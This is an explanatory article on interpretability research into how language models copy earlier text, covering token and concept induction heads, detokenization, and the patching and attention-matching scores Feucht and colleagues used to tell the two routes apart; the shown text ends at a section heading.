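# Concept induction heads and the dual-route model of copying in language models

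## Tokens, words and induction heads

Concept induction heads are parts of a language model that copy the meaning of a whole word or name from earlier in a text. They work alongside token induction heads, which copy the text itself, one fragment at a time. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) named concept induction heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* and argued that the two kinds of head give a model separate routes for repeating earlier text. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's outputs from its weights and internal activity.

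### Tokens and hidden states

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list. The list is based on how often strings of characters occur, so a common word usually has its own token, while a rarer one is split into pieces that need not mean anything. Llama-2-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, has a list of about 32,000 tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which becomes n|ort|he|astern. None of the four pieces corresponds to "north" or "east". Capitalization can also change the split, so "Hawaii" takes two tokens in this model and "hawaii" takes four.

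The model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. To produce longer text, software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

Inside the model, each token position has a vector, which in Llama-2-7b is a list of 4,096 numbers. At first the vector represents only the token at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7b), each of which adds to it. A position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

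In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers of 32 heads each, so a researcher looking for the heads that copy text has 1,024 candidates.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates an attention head into two operations. One determines which positions the head moves information from, and the other determines which information it moves.

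For the first operation, the head multiplies the hidden state at each position by two weight matrices, which gives a query vector and a key vector. It compares the query at the current position i with the key at every position j up to and including i. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. A function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

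A(i, j) = softmax over j of [query(i) · key(j)]

The weight A(i, j) is the attention that position i pays to position j. For the second operation the head uses two more matrices, the value and output weights. Their product is the OV matrix, and if x(j) is the hidden state that the head receives at position j, then

output(i) = sum over j of A(i, j) × OV × x(j)

The model adds this output to the hidden state at position i. The OV matrix does not depend on the attention weights, so knowing where a head attends is not enough to know what it copies. Elhage and colleagues mention heads in slightly larger models that attend to nearby words and copy a mixture of gender, number and tense, which helps the model choose the right pronoun. The attention pattern alone would not distinguish such a head from one that copies the words themselves.

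### The token induction circuit

Suppose a text mentions a waxwing, a bird whose name splits into the tokens w|ax|wing, and the token "w" appears again much later. To repeat the name, the model has to predict "ax" next. It can do this with two attention heads in different layers.

The earlier one is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the current hidden state. The hidden state at "ax" then encodes both the current token, "ax", and the one before it, "w".

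The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "w", its query encodes "w". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote to each hidden state, so each position's key encodes the token before it. The query therefore matches the key at "ax", which follows the earlier "w". The head attends to "ax", and its OV matrix passes on that token's identity, which raises the probability of "ax" as the next token. After the model produces "ax", the same steps lead it to predict "wing".

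Elhage and colleagues worked out this circuit in a two-layer model without feed-forward networks. Single-layer models did not develop it, because an induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer. The circuit applies the same rule to every token regardless of meaning, so it should also work on nonsense. They tested this on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the token that was due next. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, later trained an even smaller model, with one head in each of two layers, to look up the label that belonged to an item earlier in its input. Its weights were simple enough to read directly. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second uses what the first retrieved to direct its attention, and the output layer passes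 on the result.

### Two definitions of an induction head

Researchers use "induction head" in two senses. In the mechanistic sense, it is a head whose keys depend on the output of a previous-token head and whose OV matrix copies the token it attends to. Applying this definition requires tracing the connections through the weights. This is feasible in a two-layer model, but Olsson, Elhage and colleagues could not do it in models with feed-forward networks (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

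They instead defined induction heads by their behaviour, and used this definition to argue that such heads underlie much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The test uses a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's score (copying). Heads can meet both criteria to varying degrees. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measures prefix matching as the average share of attention that goes to the expected token, over five random sequences of 50 tokens. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8b, a successor of Llama-2-7b, score 0.3 or more, and a few score as high as 0.98.

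A high score does not establish that the head uses the circuit described above. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an early head looks up the position of the previous "w" and the induction head attends one place further on. The score also does not show what the head does on ordinary text, where a token may have occurred many times with different successors. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B favor the most recent successor and others the first.

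Olsson and colleagues describe one head that is especially relevant to concept induction, in layer 7 of a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. On random tokens it has a prefix matching score of 0.85, so it counts as an induction head, although its copying score is only 0.20. They gave the model one sentence in English, French and German in turn, and the head attended from each word to the word in an earlier language that matched what should come next. Its attention moved back and forth along the earlier sentence, because the languages differ in word order and in the number of tokens per word. Often the head did not directly raise the score of the correct translation, and they guessed that later layers had to process its output. The example is anecdotal, but hard to reconcile with a head that only copies tokens.

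### Why translation needs more than token copying

Suppose a prompt lists French words and then begins a matching list in English. The French for "potatoes" is "pommes de terre", which splits into four tokens (p|ommes|de|terre), while the English word splits into two (pot|atoes). Feucht and colleagues use this pair to show why token induction heads can't complete such a list. A token induction head promotes the token it attends to, so it would start repeating the French phrase. Even if its OV matrix swapped each French token for an English one, it would fail, because four tokens cannot pair off with two and "ommes" has no English counterpart. To output "pot" first, the model needs information about which vegetable the whole phrase refers to, and the first token, "p", is not enough because it could begin thousands of other words.

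If the model had a single representation of the whole phrase at some position, a head could copy it and later layers could spell it out. There is good evidence that models build such representations through detokenization, in which early layers combine the tokens of a word into one representation, usually at the word's last token. The last token is the usual location because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The representation at "Space", for example, cannot depend on whether "Needle" or "Jam" comes next.

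### Evidence that a word's meaning gathers at its last token

Feucht and colleagues found signs of this process in 2024. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take one hidden state and predict a token at or near that position. They used a separate probe for each layer and each offset, from three tokens back to one token ahead. At most positions, the probes could identify the current and preceding tokens well into the network. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for these tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. The pattern held for 5,063 prompts about well-known subjects that Llama-2-7b completed correctly and for the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. It also held in Llama-3-8b. They called the effect token erasure and suggested that a representation of the whole word overwrites the information about its individual tokens.

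Erasure is indirect evidence, because a failed linear probe shows only that the probe can no longer read the information, which could survive in another form. Erasure also detects words poorly. When it was used to split 500 Wikipedia articles into units, 44.9% of the sequences recovered from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with only about 5% for Llama-3-8b. The recovered sequences included less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles.

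Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether language models combine a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word. In one experiment they took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between them. A classifier given only the hidden state at the last token distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b. At the second-to-last token its accuracy was 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment they took the hidden state at a word's last token and inserted it, as if it were a single input token X, into the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b wrote out all the tokens of the original word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. For 22.6% of words no layer worked,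 so the model may not detokenize every word, or this test may miss some that it does.

Kaplan and colleagues also traced where the representation comes from. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first, and then this attention falls by up to 90%. The feed-forward networks then add vectors that resemble the whole word. When they artificially split words such as "eating" and removed only those vectors, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of added vectors at random had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence than the probes give, because the experiment changed the computation and measured the effect.

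### Activation patching and mean ablation

Research on concept induction repeatedly uses two kinds of intervention. In activation patching, researchers record one component's output while the model processes one prompt, then insert it at the corresponding place while the model processes another. If the second run then produces something specific to the first prompt, the inserted output carried the information responsible for it.

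*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) splits "poor" into po|or and "error" into err|or, so that both words end in the same token. Llama-2-7b reconstructs the first word well and the second badly. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on err|or and, at "or", replaced the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) with the one from po|or. The late hidden state then resembled that of "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this patch closed 53% of the gap between a failed reconstruction and a successful one, more than a patch to any other single component. The effect was about eight times smaller for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model doesn't need to merge fragments.

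The same work disputes one detail of Kaplan and colleagues' account. If the feed-forward network looked up a stored word, turning its output up or down should produce a sudden jump. Busigin and Pinter found a smooth curve instead, and concluded that the network composes the word from its parts. They tested only words that the tokenizer could also have kept as a single token. The disagreement matters little for copying, because on both accounts the last token ends up with a representation that a head could move elsewhere.

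Ablation disables a component to test whether the model needs it. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero, but later layers normally receive a nonzero output, so the zero itself can disrupt them. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over unrelated text. To test the induction head from the waxwing example, a researcher records its output on many random documents, averages the vectors, and reruns the waxwing prompt with this average replacing the head's output at every position. The average contains nothing specific to "ax". If the probability of "ax" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 (invented numbers), the model was relying on that head. If it stays at 0.9, the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may do the same job, so researchers often ablate many similar heads together. Feucht and colleagues did this in 2025, using averages over 1,024 documents from the Pile,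 a large collection of mostly English text.

### The hypothesis of two routes

By 2024, researchers had found a circuit that copies single tokens and had good evidence that whole words have their own representations. They had not found a component that copies those representations from one place in a text to another. In April 2025, Feucht and three colleagues at Northeastern University proposed that concept induction heads do this. Three of the four had also written the paper on token erasure.

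The proposed dual-route model of induction is named after a theory of how people read. On the verbatim route, token induction heads attend to the next token and copy it exactly. On the meaning route, concept induction heads attend to the end of a word, where detokenization has stored the word's representation, and copy that representation to the current position. Later parts of the model then turn it back into tokens, in whatever language fits the context. The routes run in parallel. Random tokens have no meaning to copy, so only the verbatim route can copy them. Translation depends on the meaning route, and either route can copy a familiar English word.

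Olsson and colleagues had suggested a simpler possibility in 2022, that the same heads might do both jobs. These heads would copy tokens when they read a position's raw token information, and copy something more abstract when they read what earlier layers had built from it. Ablation can help decide between the two ideas. If the same heads do both jobs, disabling them should damage both translation and the copying of nonsense. If the routes are separate, a researcher should be able to disable either one and leave the other working.

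## Finding the heads that copy tokens and the heads that copy words

Researchers need to know which heads belong to each route before they can disable one and leave the other working. Olsson and colleagues' prefix matching test is less suited to heads that copy words, because these may not attend to the token to be copied next. Feucht and colleagues instead used activation patching on an artificial copying task to rank every head by its effect on the model's predictions. They assumed nothing about where a head attends, so they could later use attention patterns as a separate check.

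### A clean prompt and a corrupted one

Each prompt has two halves with a newline token between them. The first half is a sequence of random tokens followed by a word of several tokens. The second half repeats the random tokens and stops after the first token of the word. For "waxwing", with three random tokens standing in for the whole sequence, the prompt could look like this:

lamp | 13 | ver | w | ax | wing | newline | lamp | 13 | ver | w

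The next token should be "ax", and the first half contains everything the model needs to predict it. This is the clean prompt. To make the corrupted prompt, Feucht and colleagues replace every token in the first half with a new random one and keep the second half as it was:

oak | if | 7 | run | by | ment | newline | lamp | 13 | ver | w

Now the only trace of "waxwing" is the final "w", which could begin many words. Both prompts in this example have eleven tokens, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

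Tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary can include some that rarely appeared in the model's training data, and these can distort the results. To avoid them, Feucht and colleagues shuffle the tokens of a random document from the Pile. The result is nonsense but not perfectly random, because a shuffled article about chess still contains a lot of chess terms.

### Patching one head at a time

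For one head and one word, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the head's output at the second "ver", the last position before the word.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and note the probability of "ax" after the final "w".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the head's output at "ver" with the recorded one. Note the probability of "ax" again.
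4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the one in step 3.

The researchers repeat this for every word, average the results, and move on to the next head. Each model they studied has 1,024 heads, and they used 1,024 words, so a full search takes about a million patched runs per model.

The patch goes in at "ver", where the model predicts "w", and the measurement comes one position later, at "w", where the model predicts "ax". Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, a talk about later work, illustrates the same idea with "I hear the cardinals!", in which "cardinals" splits into card|inals. The patch goes in at "the", just before the word would appear for the second time. If the patch raises the probability of "card", the head may be copying only that token, but if it raises the probability of "inals" one position later, the head may have copied the whole word.

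### The two scores

Let c1, c2 and so on be the tokens of a word c, and let x′n be the position of the last random token in the second half ("ver" in the example). For head h in layer l,

concept copying score(l, h) = average over words c of [P(c2 | corrupted prompt, patched at x′n) − P(c2 | corrupted prompt)]

"Patched" means the output of this one head comes from the clean prompt. Suppose the model gives "ax" a probability of 0.0200 in the corrupted prompt and 0.0212 after the patch (invented numbers). Then "waxwing" contributes 0.0012 to the average. If the only other word contributes 0.0008, the head's score is 0.0010. A score can be negative if the patch tends to make the right token less likely.

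To find token induction heads, Feucht and colleagues change two things. They append random tokens r1, r2 and so on instead of a word, and they measure the probability of the first of these tokens:

token copying score(l, h) = average over random sequences r of [P(r1 | corrupted prompt, patched at x′n) − P(r1 | corrupted prompt)]

In the example, roof|8|est might replace "waxwing". The clean prompt then contains "ver" followed by "roof". The researchers patch one head at the second "ver" and measure the probability of "roof" at that position. If the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0051, this sequence contributes 0.0050.

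"Waxwing" itself would not help here. The patch might well raise the probability of "w" at "ver", but either kind of head could be responsible. Feucht and colleagues recorded this measurement too, along with the probability of the second random token, so there are four in all:

| Appended after the random sequence | Probability of the first token, read at the patched position | Probability of the second token, read one position later |
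|---|---|---|
| A word or name | Recorded but not used, since both kinds of head could raise it | Concept copying score |
| More random tokens | Token copying score | Baseline for heads that copy several arbitrary tokens |

### Why these measurements separate the two kinds of head

The second token of a word is informative because a token induction head should have little effect on it. At "ver", such a head copies "w". But "w" is already the last token of both prompts, so copying it doesn't help the model predict "ax". A representation of the whole word does help. Feucht and colleagues explain on their project page that a head that carries the meaning of a multi-token word should have information about all of its tokens, so it should raise the probability of later tokens as well as the next one. The concept copying score counts only the second token, so a head can score well whether or not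 it also promotes the first.

It also matters that the patch goes in at "ver" rather than "w". In the clean prompt, an ordinary token induction head at the final "w" would attend to the earlier "ax" and copy it, so patching heads at that position would find token induction heads again. With the patch one position earlier, the heads at "w" still attend to the corrupted first half, which has no "ax" to copy.

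The token copying score uses random tokens because only the verbatim route can copy them, so a head that promotes "roof" in this setting must be using the token's identity. The random tokens before the word are there to make it unpredictable from its context. After "I hear the", a model might give "cardinals" some probability without any copying, but nothing in "lamp 13 ver" makes "waxwing" likely.

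For the words, Feucht and colleagues took 1,024 subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass", where the subject is the musician's name. They chose names of different token lengths in equal proportions. Names suit the purpose because earlier research on how models recall facts had found that information about a subject gathers at its last token. They could also have used ordinary multi-token words, but the work on token erasure had suggested that models treat the two alike. This assumption is reasonable, but the scores directly measure only the copying of names, and other experiments are needed to establish that the same heads copy common nouns.

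### What the concept copying score cannot detect

The patch changes the hidden state at "ver", but the model predicts "ax" from the hidden state at "w". Only attention moves information between positions, so the patch can affect the prediction only if a head in a later layer attends from "w" to "ver" and brings the information across. This constraint follows from the model's architecture, and it matters most for heads near the end of the network, which have few layers after them.

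A head in the last layer has a concept copying score of exactly zero, whatever it copies, because no later layer can move the information to "w", combine it with the fact that the word has already begun, and arrive at "ax". This rules out 32 of the 1,024 heads in each model. Heads a few layers earlier are probably at a disadvantage too, because few layers remain to carry out these steps. The token copying score has no such limit because it is measured at the patched position itself, where even a last-layer head can change the prediction.

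The design also suggests two ways a head could score well without copying a complete word. The first involves names of only two tokens, where the second token is also the last. A head that attended to the end of such a name and copied only the last token would raise that token's probability without representing the whole name. The same head would gain nothing on longer names, where the second token is in the middle, so the mixture of lengths reduces this problem but does not remove it.

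The other possibility is that a head copies only part of a word's meaning. Suppose a head conveyed only that the next word is a kind of bird. Since the word begins with "w", this could be enough to make "ax" more likely, along with the second tokens of other birds' names. The head would be semantic, but it would not have copied "waxwing". Feucht and colleagues present the link between the second token and the whole word as a hypothesis, and the score is best read as a way to find candidate heads.

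### Small effects and one outlier

Feucht and colleagues computed both scores for every head in four models of similar size: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Pythia-6.9b (from the research group EleutherAI). Their training data ranged from 0.3 trillion tokens for Pythia-6.9b to more than 15 trillion for Llama-3-8b.

The concept copying scores are tiny in absolute terms. The highest in Llama-2-7b is 0.0011, for head 14.1 (head 1 in layer 14), which means that patching this head raises the probability of a name's second token by about a tenth of a percentage point on average. The next-highest score is roughly ten times lower, so Feucht and colleagues set the color scale of their plot by the second-highest head to keep the other heads visible. Head 14.1 also has the model's highest score as a function vector head, meaning a head whose output carries information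 about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate.

The heads could still be important despite such numbers. The patch changes only one head out of 1,024, while all the others still process a prompt in which the name never appeared. The signal then has to travel to the next position. In ordinary copying, a concept induction head could also act again at "w", but the test leaves this out. If many heads each supply a small part of the signal, none of them will have much effect alone. Feucht later said that the concept heads seem to work together, and gave this as the reason for studying the top-k heads as a group.

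The scores are therefore more useful for ranking heads than for measuring how much each one matters. There is also no obvious score above which a head counts as a concept induction head, so later experiments vary k to see what changes. Far down the list, heads' scores differ by much less than one part in ten thousand, so whether a head ranks 60th or 70th may well depend on which names were in the sample.

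### Do the heads copy words or lists of tokens?

A head that copied several tokens at once, whether or not they formed a word, would also raise the probability of a name's second token. Feucht and colleagues used the second random token to test for this. If a head copies arbitrary lists, patching it should make "8" more likely after "roof", just as it makes "ax" more likely after "w".

Some heads do have this effect, but in all four models the largest effects are at most a third as large as those of the heads that promote the second tokens of names. Feucht and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that concept heads copy meaningful units. The baseline is a fair control in one respect, since the signal has to reach the next position in both cases and late heads are equally limited.

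In other respects the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the scores are differences in probability, which depend on the starting probability. A patch that doubles a token's odds adds about one percentage point if the token began at 1%, but only about a thousandth of a point if it began at 0.001%. The second token of a name often starts with a higher probability, because "Paul" already makes some surnames likely, while "roof" doesn't make "8" more likely. A head that raised the odds by the same factor in both cases would therefore appear to favor names. Comparing changes in log-odds would largely remove this problem.

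If the threefold difference is between the single largest effect of each kind, then in Llama-2-7b it depends on one outlier, head 14.1. A third of its score of 0.0011 is still more than three times the score of the second-best concept head, so the baseline would be little help in judging the rest of the ranking. Evidence that those heads copy meaning would have to come from tasks such as translation, where copying a list of tokens does not help.

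### Where the heads sit

Feucht and colleagues plotted the layers of the 16 highest-scoring heads of each kind. Concept heads cluster in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more often appear late. In OLMo-2-7b, for example, the top four concept heads are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17, and three of the top four token heads are in layers 9, 18 and 21. The ranges overlap, so a head's depth is only a rough guide to its type.

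This arrangement fits the proposed mechanism. Detokenization takes several layers, so a concept head placed too early would have no finished word to copy. If the head were placed too late, the model would have few layers left to turn the meaning back into tokens. A token induction head has fewer constraints, because it can promote the next token directly from any layer after the previous-token head it relies on.

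But the test itself may produce part of the difference between the two distributions. It gives last-layer heads a concept copying score of zero and probably underrates heads just before them, while it measures token copying equally well at every depth. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a head in layer 20 of 32 still has many layers after it that could pass its signal on, yet the top concept heads are mostly in layers before that.

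Research on a different task gives some independent support. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose a pronoun for someone mentioned earlier. In their examples, a text introduces a technician as "they", sometimes mentions a customer as "she", and then returns to the technician. A model could reuse the pronoun the text gave the technician, fall back on a stereotype about technicians, or repeat the most recent pronoun. Trinley and colleagues analyzed attention heads and concluded that the first two strategies share a localized route that copies the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, while repeating the latest pronoun depends on a distributed route that copies surface forms.

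They also trained a method to find directions in the hidden state that carry each strategy, so that swapping them between prompts changes the chosen pronoun. In six models, the directions for repeating the latest pronoun were distinct from the others, while those for the stated pronoun and the stereotype largely behaved alike. The resemblance to the layout that Feucht and colleagues found is encouraging, but each pronoun is a single token with no second token to predict, so these results concern a related kind of copying and do not replicate the concept copying score.

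### How far the two rankings overlap

Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the top-k heads for copying tokens and the top-k heads for copying words, and no positive correlation between the two scores in any model. If the same heads did both, as Olsson and colleagues had thought possible, heads that ranked high on one score should tend to rank high on the other.

| Model | Training text, in trillions of tokens | Correlation between concept and token copying scores | Overlap among the top heads, for small k |
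|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2 | Negative | Lower |
| Llama-3-8b | More than 15 | None | Lower |
| OLMo-2-7b | 4 | Negative | Higher |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 | Negative | Higher |

The division of labor between heads is a strong tendency with exceptions. Some heads appear in the top 64 of both rankings, though two unrelated rankings of 1,024 heads would share four of their top 64 on average by chance. Feucht and colleagues still think each model has a few heads that do both kinds of copying, partly because of where those heads attend.

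The correlations deserve less weight than the overlap. Only a minority of heads do much copying of either kind, so a correlation over all 1,024 mostly describes heads that are irrelevant to the question. The correlation could also be more negative than it should be, because heads in the last layers cannot achieve a high concept copying score. If strong token heads tend to be in those layers, they will score low on concept copying even if some of them also copy words.

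## Checking where each kind of head attends

Feucht and colleagues checked their rankings against predictions of where each kind of head should attend. Suppose a text contains "in the windowpane" and later repeats "in the". Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into window|p|ane. A head that copies single tokens should attend from the second "the" to "window", the next token to copy. A head that copies whole words should attend to "ane" instead, because the model represents a word's meaning at its last token.

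Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b the phrase "the false azure in the windowpane" and then repeated it up to its second "the". From there, the top token heads attended mostly to "window", and the top concept heads mostly to "ane", the end of the word. If the top concept heads had attended only to "window", that would have been evidence against the meaning route. They could not have been copying "windowpane" as a whole, because at "window" the word could still turn out to be "windowsill".

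### Next-token and last-token matching scores

To measure this over many words, they used prompts like the clean ones for the copying scores, with names of two to five tokens, but did no patching and stopped each prompt just before the name would appear again. With "windowpane" standing in for a name:

lamp | 13 | ver | window | p | ane | newline | lamp | 13 | ver

Let x′n be the last position (the second "ver"), let cm be the last token of word c, and let W(i, j) be the value-weighted attention from position i to position j, which the next part defines. Then for head h in layer l,

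last-token matching score(l, h) = average over words c of W(x′n, cm)

For the other score, random tokens r1, r2 and so on replace the word:

next-token matching score(l, h) = average over random sequences r of W(x′n, r1)

The next-token score is Olsson and colleagues' prefix matching score with the weighting added. Because the two scores come from different prompts, they need not add up to one, and a head can score high on both.

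Last-token scores tend to be lower than next-token scores. Feucht and colleagues think this is because attention can spread over the length of a word. For example, after window|p the model may already have predicted "windowpane". In that case "p" also holds a usable representation of the word, and a concept head may divide its attention between "p" and "ane". A last-token score of 0.3 can therefore indicate a stronger preference for the word than a next-token score of 0.3 indicates for the token.

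### Value-weighted attention

Because attention weights sum to one, a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere, often to the marker at the start of the text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended on passages from novels. About 60% of the attention went to such default positions, which include the start of the text and newlines.

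This attention has little effect if the vectors at those positions are short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens in BERT, an earlier language model. BERT's heads gave large weights to the token that separates two passages, but the vectors they moved from it were short, so it contributed little to their output. The paper proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. In a German-to-English translation system, these products were more accurate than the raw weights for matching words between the two languages.

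Feucht and colleagues use a version of this. If A(i, j) is the ordinary attention weight and |v(j)| is the length of the head's value vector at position j, then

W(i, j) = A(i, j) × |v(j)| / sum over k of [A(i, k) × |v(k)|]

Here is an example with invented numbers for one head at the second "the":

| Position attended to | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product | Value-weighted attention |
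|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of text | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| window | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| p | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| ane | 0.12 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

After weighting, "ane" accounts for 60% of the total. The weighted values better describe where the head's output comes from than the raw weights, which suggest that the head is mostly idle.

The weighted numbers are shares, however, and do not measure how much the head moves. The products in the example add up to 0.40. If the head attended only to "ane", the product would be 2.0, so the head moves at most a fifth of what it could. A head can therefore have a high matching score and still affect the prediction very little. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the vector after the output weights, whereas Feucht and colleagues measure the value vector before them. The output weights can shrink some vectors more than others,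 so Feucht and colleagues' simpler method is an approximation.

### What the correlations permit

Feucht and colleagues averaged the scores over 2,048 names. In Llama-2-7b, the top 16 token heads tend to have high next-token scores, and the top 16 concept heads tend to have high last-token scores. Across the model's heads, token copying correlates with next-token matching at r = 0.63, and concept copying correlates with last-token matching at r = 0.44. Both correlations are also significant in the other three models, though Feucht and colleagues call the scatterplots "quite noisy".

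Squaring the correlations shows that, in a linear fit, attention to the next token accounts for about 40% of the variation in token copying scores, and attention to the last token accounts for about 19% of the variation in concept copying scores. Both correlations have p < 0.001, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance, but with 1,024 heads a correlation of only about 0.10 would pass that threshold. Many heads could still be exceptions to either relationship.

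Some heads may attend to "ane" without copying the word, for instance because they pass on only that it is a singular noun. Other heads may help to copy the word while attending to "p", to the newline after the word, or to the current position if an earlier head has already brought the word's meaning there.

The limits of the concept copying score also affect the correlation of 0.44. Last-layer heads score zero wherever they attend, which probably lowers the correlation. Assuming r is the usual Pearson coefficient, the outlier, head 14.1, could raise or lower it. A rank correlation would be less sensitive to that head.

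Later work on a different task shows that a head's output can differ greatly from the text it attends to. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that retrieve answers from a passage without copying its words. In their example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and promotes "Yuki", the answer to the question. They scored each head by how much its output from the relevant passage promoted the correct answer. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, measured from 0 to 1, from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads that attend to the token the model is about to produce reduced it only to 0.292.

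Attention was still informative in these experiments. A third ranking, based on attention to the relevant passage as a whole, reduced the overlap to 0.148, and in one of the six models the sets of heads it selected were more damaging than those selected by the output-based ranking. For concept induction, this means that a high last-token matching score makes a head a better candidate, but showing that the head copies meaning requires measuring its effect on the model's output.

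### Heads that copy the next "thing"

Some heads do not fit either description neatly. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score, but it also has a fairly high last-token matching score and attends to "ane" in the windowpane example. Head 13.23 is one of the top concept heads, but its next-token matching score of about 0.20 means that about a fifth of its weighted attention on random tokens goes to the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether token or concept.

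A concept head would be expected to get a high next-token score on random tokens because many of them are complete words. "Lamp" is a single token, so its first token is also its last. A head that always attends to the end of the next word would attend to "lamp" and gain a high next-token score without ever copying a fragment. This could explain head 13.23. A researcher could check this by computing the next-token score separately for complete words and for fragments such as "ver". If the head attends only to the complete words, it is an ordinary concept head.

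Head 11.2 is harder to explain this way because it is also one of the strongest heads for copying random tokens. It may attend to the end of whatever unit the model has recognized and promote the token there. Or it could contain two partly separate mechanisms, since the architecture doesn't limit a head to one function. The matching scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How a head finds the word

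The scores also don't show how a concept head locates "ane". A token induction head finds "window" because a previous-token head has marked it as following "the". The token before "ane" is "p", so the same kind of mark would not lead a concept head there. Some information about what came before the whole word must be present at "ane".

Measurements from Mistral-7B suggest one possibility. Oskin found that the key at a position carries traces of several preceding tokens, which weaken with distance. The token itself contributes a component of length 4.9, and the four tokens before it contribute 2.6, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3, from nearest to farthest. In "the window|p|ane", "the" is three places before "ane", so its trace would be weak but present. Oskin did not connect this to concept heads, and detokenization might store the preceding context in another way.

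If concept heads use such traces, they find a word by its surrounding tokens even though they then copy its meaning. Feucht and colleagues' matching prompts cannot rule this out, because the random tokens before the name repeat exactly. This leaves open whether induction heads in ordinary text can find a word when its surroundings have changed.

In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) studied a case where the wording varies. For example, "Ana will work in Peru or Chile this year, or in Kenya or Peru next year" might be followed by "She will work in Peru or Chile or Kenya or". Ending with "Peru" would normally be redundant, but here the repetition makes sense because the two mentions belong to different years. People completed such passages with the repeated name 72% of the time, compared with 28% after a plain list of the same names.

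Boguraev and colleagues measured how strongly the top nine induction heads in Llama-2-7b from Feucht and colleagues' work attended from the blank to each name in the first sentence. When the last pair had the same order in both sentences ("Kenya or Peru"), the heads attended strongly to the second "Peru". When the first sentence had "Peru or Kenya" instead, they attended to it much less. After the plain list, this attention disappeared.

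Token induction predicts all three results. In the matching case, "Kenya or" comes just before the earlier "Peru", so a head can find the name from the preceding tokens. The reversed pair and the plain list both lack that string. In a separate patching experiment, Boguraev and colleagues showed that the hidden states at each mention of a repeated name also encode that mention's context, such as the subject someone will study there. This information could have helped, but the heads' attention still depended on word order, which made no significant difference to people.

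This is weak evidence about concept heads in particular. Boguraev and colleagues do not specify whether they used the token ranking or the concept ranking, and every name in their test was a single token, so the next token and the last token were the same. The result is to be expected if the nine heads were token heads, but if they were concept heads, it would suggest that concept heads also rely on surface form to find what they copy.

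Oskin studied novels and found heads that depended less on exact wording. He identified 16 heads in Mistral-7B that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict what follows, and compared them with a rule that picks the occurrence whose preceding words match best. The heads and the rule agreed about half the time. In roughly a tenth of cases the heads were right and the rule was wrong, and in about four fifths of those, the occurrence the heads attended to shared no preceding token with the current text. It was typically in the same scene or about the same character. Meaning therefore seems to influence which occurrence a head attends to, although the comparison covered only places where the current token had already appeared.

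### Finding distant passages by word and by description

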